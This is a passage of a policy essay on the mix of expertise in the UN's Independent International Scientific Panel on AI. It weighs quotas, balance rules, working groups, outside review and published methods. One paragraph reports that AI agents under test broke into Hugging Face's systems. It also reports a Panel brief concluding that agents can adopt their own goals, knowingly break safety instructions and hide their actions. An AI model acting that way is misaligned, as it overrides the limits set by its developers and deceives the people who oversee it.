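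Low quotas risk tokenism. If the UN reserved one seat for law, it could claim to have legal expertise on the Panel, but a human rights lawyer in that seat may know little about competition law or liability. Groups also tend to neglect what only one member knows. Reserving three seats would reduce both problems but leave two fewer for other disciplines.

### An example with 40 seats

The UN's limits on nationality are exact, but the resolution gives no figures for regional or gender balance, so this example uses the actual Panel's balance as the target. The Panel's members have 37 nationalities, and the United Nations counts 19 women and 21 men among them.

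**The UN Panel by regional group (own count)**

| Regional group | Seats | Women | From computing | Seats left after one economist, one lawyer and one security expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 8 | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| Asia-Pacific | 10 | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| Eastern Europe | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 4 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Western Europe and others | 15 | 7 | 11 | 12 |
| Total | 40 | 19 | 31 | 25 |

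Suppose the UN required at least three economists, three lawyers and three security experts. Leslie Teo is an economist, and Andrei Neznamov, who works on AI governance, might count as a lawyer. Without counting Neznamov, the UN would need eight new people. If they all replaced members from computing, the number of computing seats would fall from 31 to 23, which is 58% of the Panel.

The limit of two members per country would seldom prevent an appointment. Thirty-four countries have one member each, and more than 150 have none. But China, Germany and the United States already have two each, so an American economist could join only if Vipin Kumar or Martha Palmer left. The American limit wouldn't affect an Indian economist at an American university, because members are counted by citizenship, not by where they work.

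Regional and gender balance are also manageable as long as they apply to the whole list. A man could replace a woman in one region if a woman replaced a man in another. But if every region wanted its own economist, lawyer and security expert, Eastern Europe would have no seats left for computer scientists, and Latin America and the Caribbean would have one left.

The supply of candidates is a harder limit. The UN has not published the fields of its 2,600 applicants. Suppose, for illustration, that 3% were lawyers and that one in ten of those had an outstanding record on AI. That would leave about eight strong lawyers, on average less than one for each of the ten combinations of region and sex. The selectors could find three good lawyers, but they would have little choice about where they came from. They would have to balance the list with the other seats, which might mean turning down a better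 computer scientist from the same region as one of the lawyers.

A quota of three seats for security experts might not add a new discipline to the Panel. An arms-control specialist would have little to contribute, because the Panel can't cover military AI. A cybersecurity researcher would fit better, but most are computer scientists. If computer scientists filled all three seats, computing would hold 26 seats, or 65%.

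The UN would also have to choose which computer scientists to replace. About 17 of the 31 work on machine learning, and ten clearly work on other things. Selectors who wanted to protect technical knowledge would probably take the eight seats from those ten. Adding lawyers this way would remove several of the computer scientists who know most about AI's effects on people.

If the eight came from the 17 instead, the remaining nine could still staff the working group on AI science, since seven groups of equal size would have fewer than six members each. But they would have little time to check technical claims in the other six groups, so critics of quotas are right that technical depth would suffer, though the loss would depend heavily on who left.

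### Balance without quotas

The United States has had a looser rule for half a century. The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 requires the membership of federal advisory committees to be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented" and in terms of the committee's functions.

The rule requires a balance of points of view rather than disciplines, so an agency could satisfy it with three economists who disagree. A panel drawn from ten fields could still break the rule if its members all think alike. Because the rule also refers to functions, an agency can argue that a technical committee needs mostly engineers.

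In 2004, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that official guidance did not explain what agencies should find out about candidates' views. It also found that some agencies had appointed experts as "representatives" of outside groups, which exempted them from the usual conflict-of-interest checks. The auditors recommended clearer guidance and pointed to good practices, such as asking the public to comment on proposed members. They examined procedures, so their report does not show whether better-balanced committees gave better advice.

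Judges have disagreed about whether courts can enforce such a vague phrase, but at least one has enforced the rule in an extreme case. In 2020, a federal judge ruled that a presidential commission on policing had broken it because every member came from law enforcement. The UN Panel has nine members from outside computing, so even a strict court might well accept it under a similar rule.

Since 1997, US law has required the National Academies, which advise the government on science, to publish the names and biographies of the people they plan to appoint to study committees and to let the public comment. They must also try to make each committee fairly balanced for its task. Their own policy distinguishes a conflict of interest from a strong opinion, which need not disqualify someone if other members offset it.

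The UN could borrow the comment period with little difficulty. In February 2026, only eight days passed between the announcement of the 40 nominees and the vote. If the UN had listed each nominee's field and allowed a month for comments, outsiders could have pointed out that the Panel had one economist and no biologist. The Secretary-General could have ignored them, but he would have known about the imbalance. The drawback is that governments and companies could use the month to campaign against nominees they disliked.

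### Working groups with outside experts

All of these rules concern how members are chosen, and the current members serve until February 2029. The resolution contains no procedure for removing or replacing them. The UN General Assembly may reconsider the Panel's terms of reference at its 82nd session, which begins in September 2027, but a quota agreed then would probably apply only to the next set of members. Reopening the text could also revive the dispute over how much influence governments should have on the Panel.

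The members can already set up working groups and consult outside experts without such a vote. They can also elect up to three vice-chairs, who help write the rules of procedure. A vice-chair from outside computing would give another discipline a say in those rules without changing the membership.

Morse, Trager and Lall developed the most detailed plan for working groups at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research programme at the University of Oxford. They wrote it in April 2025 for the two-tier panel in the first draft resolution, so parts of it do not fit the Panel that the Assembly created. They proposed an expert committee of 15 to 20 people and four working groups, each with 15 to 20 outside experts:

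- AI capabilities and risks;
- AI's effects on the economy and society;
- access to AI, including training and use;
- AI and the UN's Sustainable Development Goals.

A member of the expert committee would chair each group, and the committee would choose the group's experts for two-year terms. An organisation with relevant experience would provide a vice-chair and keep the work going when experts left. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, could help run the group on capabilities and risks. No more than three experts in each group could have ties to industry.

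Morse and colleagues argue that different subjects need "different types of scientific expertise and disciplinary training". They want a balance of disciplines across the four groups as a whole, but would not require it within each group. The group on capabilities could then consist mainly of computer scientists, while economists and sociologists worked on the effects. This would also remove the need to find a lawyer for every technical discussion.

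A panel could also divide the disciplines among working groups, as the IPCC has done. One group would cover what AI can do and how dangerous it is, including misuse and loss of control, and another would cover the economy and society. If every criminologist and political scientist joined the second group, the people assessing misuse might know little about the people who would attempt it. Requiring two or three members from other fields in each group would reduce this problem but take a few seats from technical experts.

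The advantage of adding people over replacing them is that nobody would have to leave. The UN would have to replace 11 members from computing with people from other fields to bring computing's share down to half. If the members instead invited 22 outsiders from other fields to join the working groups, half of the 62 people involved would come from computing.

But outsiders would have less power than members. The resolution mentions only informal consultation, and only the Panel's members can agree to its reports. Under the Oxford plan, too, the expert committee would write the annual report and so decide how much of each group's work reached governments. Economists could write a careful chapter on wages, and the committee could still cut it to one alarming sentence in the summary. Morse and colleagues suggest reserving some committee posts for particular subjects, such as AI and the economy,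 which would help if the person appointed were an economist.

The plan would need 60 to 80 outside experts. Each group would publish a report, update it six months later, and hold "bi-weekly" meetings, presumably one a fortnight. At that rate, four groups would hold about 104 meetings a year. The UN Panel held more than 60 in three months, so the plan might reduce the burden on each person, but a secretariat would have to recruit and coordinate many more people. Morse and colleagues expect the workload to drive some experts away.

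Governments would gain power under this plan. A council of 40 states would approve the annual report, and a two-thirds majority could change its wording. The UN Panel could adopt the working groups without the council. It probably should if the aim is to add social scientists, because governments tend to object to findings about failed policies.

### Specialist authors and reviewers

The Safety Report can change its mix faster than the UN Panel can, because its chair appoints the writers. He can recruit a labour economist for one chapter and a virologist for another, then choose different people for the next edition. But a chair can drop a discipline just as easily.

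The UN Panel could invite specialists to draft individual sections, but its 40 members would still have to agree to the text and share responsibility for claims that few of them could check. They might defer to the specialist too readily, or cut the parts they did not understand. If the Panel appointed two specialists from the same field, one to write the section and another to criticise it, members could judge the draft without learning the subject themselves.

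Outside review is simpler, and reviewers would probably have caught the Preliminary Report's mistakes about European human rights law and new kinds of jobs. Reviewers usually see a draft too late to add a missing subject, but sending them the outline first would take perhaps two weeks and solve much of that problem.

The main drawback of review is the time it takes. The next annual report is due in May 2027. If the Panel gave reviewers nine weeks, as IPBES did for its fast-track report, then spent four weeks on their comments and two on production, it would need a full draft by mid-January. Members would have about 14 weeks from early October to write it, roughly the same as the three months they had for all their work on the Preliminary Report. Reviewers also wouldn't see a section on a model released in February unless the members asked for a second, shorter round.

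Someone would also have to answer the comments. Forty reviewers making 30 comments each would produce 1,200, which would take the unpaid members 100 hours to answer at five minutes per comment. A panel in a hurry could easily collect comments and ignore most of them. In Tech Policy Press, Tucker and colleagues propose that the Panel publish its responses to experts' feedback. That would take longer still, but it would show whether an economist's objection had changed anything.

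### Commissioned papers and thematic briefs

The Panel could also ask a team of specialists for a background paper, publish it under the specialists' names and use it in the annual report. Members who disagreed with the paper would not have to endorse it. A paper on AI and wages by five labour economists would add more knowledge of that subject than one extra economist on the Panel could.

Papers cost money, though, and the Panel has little of its own. The UN General Assembly told the Secretary-General to support it "within existing resources" and invited voluntary contributions from governments, companies and foundations. A donor who paid for a paper on child safety but not for one on discrimination would influence the agenda, even if the authors were independent. Tucker and colleagues want the Panel's funding pooled or ring-fenced so that no government's money is tied to a particular report.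 With a pooled fund, the Panel's members would decide which papers to commission.

The members can also write short briefs themselves between annual reports. According to the United Nations, they had already planned three, on the environment, child safety and governance instruments, and were considering others on AI in space, quantum technology, courts and financial markets. Several of these subjects would require specialists the Panel lacks.

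In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose website developers use to share AI models. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) announces the first brief by the members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, published on 21 September. The brief covers the incident and the risk of losing control of AI, and concludes that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they are doing.

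The choice of subject was defensible. The incident was serious and recent, and the Panel had always planned to respond to events. The members also needed little outside help to understand the technology. If the Panel puts first the briefs it can produce fastest, computer science, its strongest discipline, will tend to have an advantage, because computer scientists can start writing at once, while nobody can start a brief on the environment until someone finds the experts.

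Other disciplines were still relevant to this brief. It reviews safety practices from aviation and medicine, such as incident reporting, and suggests that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security between countries. The Panel has a physician but no specialist in aviation safety or international security. A short paper commissioned from air accident investigators could have covered how pilots came to report their own mistakes and whether AI companies have similar reasons to report theirs.

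Oweke notes that briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than annual reports. The Panel released its brief on Hugging Face as an "advance unedited version" in time for world leaders' visit to New York. A narrow group writing quickly and with little review is more likely to repeat its blind spots, so the members have more reason to involve outsiders in briefs than in annual reports, but less time to do it.

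### A published method

None of the proposals from Tucker and colleagues would reserve a seat for any field. They want the Panel to publish how it assesses evidence, chooses and ranks topics, and handles minority views, and what level of agreement it counts as consensus. They also want meeting summaries and consistent language for how certain each finding is. The members could adopt all of this themselves. A separate proposal, for a permanent committee on conflicts of interest, includes "attention to balance in author teams" and would need help from governments and the UN secretariat.

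A method for ranking topics would have to specify whose ratings count and how to combine them. Suppose the 31 members from computing rated loss of control at 8 out of 10 and discrimination at 5, while the other nine did the opposite, although surveys give little reason to expect such a neat split. A simple average would put loss of control at 7.3 and discrimination at 5.7. If the two groups counted equally, both topics would score 6.5. Publishing the method would let readers see that the order depended on this choice, though it would not show which average is right.

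The UN Panel's members already acknowledge that experts disagree. At an event on the day the first brief came out, Bengio distinguished what scientists know about AI's risks from what they can only "plausibly extrapolate", and said experts still disagree about the extrapolations. The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks* also quotes Joëlle Barral, the Panel's member from Google DeepMind, who said "investing in fear is not that helpful". Governments would learn more if the Panel reported such disagreements for each finding. For example, it could say how many members accepted a forecast and give the main reason the others did not.

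Morse and colleagues propose a similar rule, under which the annual report would include "all credible positions" on an issue. Their reason is that people can finish a report sooner if they don't have to agree, which is also why many editors like the approach. But if a majority from computing decides which positions are credible, a lone economist's objection might be left out. A safer rule would let any member add a short dissent, signed or anonymous, without the majority's permission.

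Signed dissents could expose members to pressure from employers or governments, and detailed minutes might make members less willing to change their minds. Anonymous dissents would protect members, but readers couldn't tell whether an objection to a paragraph on wages came from the Panel's economist. The Panel could instead give the dissenter's field without their name, but that would identify anyone who is the only member from their field.

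Publishing a method would cost much less than adding members, and it would help readers judge how far the Panel's mix affects its reports. But it would not supply missing knowledge. If nobody on the Panel knows the research on AI in welfare offices, a transparent ranking will show only that nobody proposed the subject.

### Plans for the 2027 report

The UN Panel has promised wider consultation but given few details. At its first meeting, Guterres told the members they would set their own priorities and working methods and "form focused working groups" (*Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*), and they formed seven. In the Preliminary Report, they promised "structured consultations and close engagement with the scientific community" and said they would take account of the governance conference in Geneva. In a July press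 release, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) called the 2027 report its first comprehensive one and said more briefs would follow.

These statements do not specify how many outside experts the Panel will consult, which fields they will come from, or whether they will write text or only comment on it. The statements also leave open whether the seven groups will continue in their present form.

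Inviting outside experts will not necessarily widen the mix. After the brief on Hugging Face came out, Guterres encouraged experts "from frontier AI labs and AI safety institutes" to engage further, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. These experts would know a great deal about AI agents, but many would come from computing, as 31 of the Panel's members already do. For the 2027 report, the Panel could first invite experts from fields where it has one member or none, starting with economics, biology and law.
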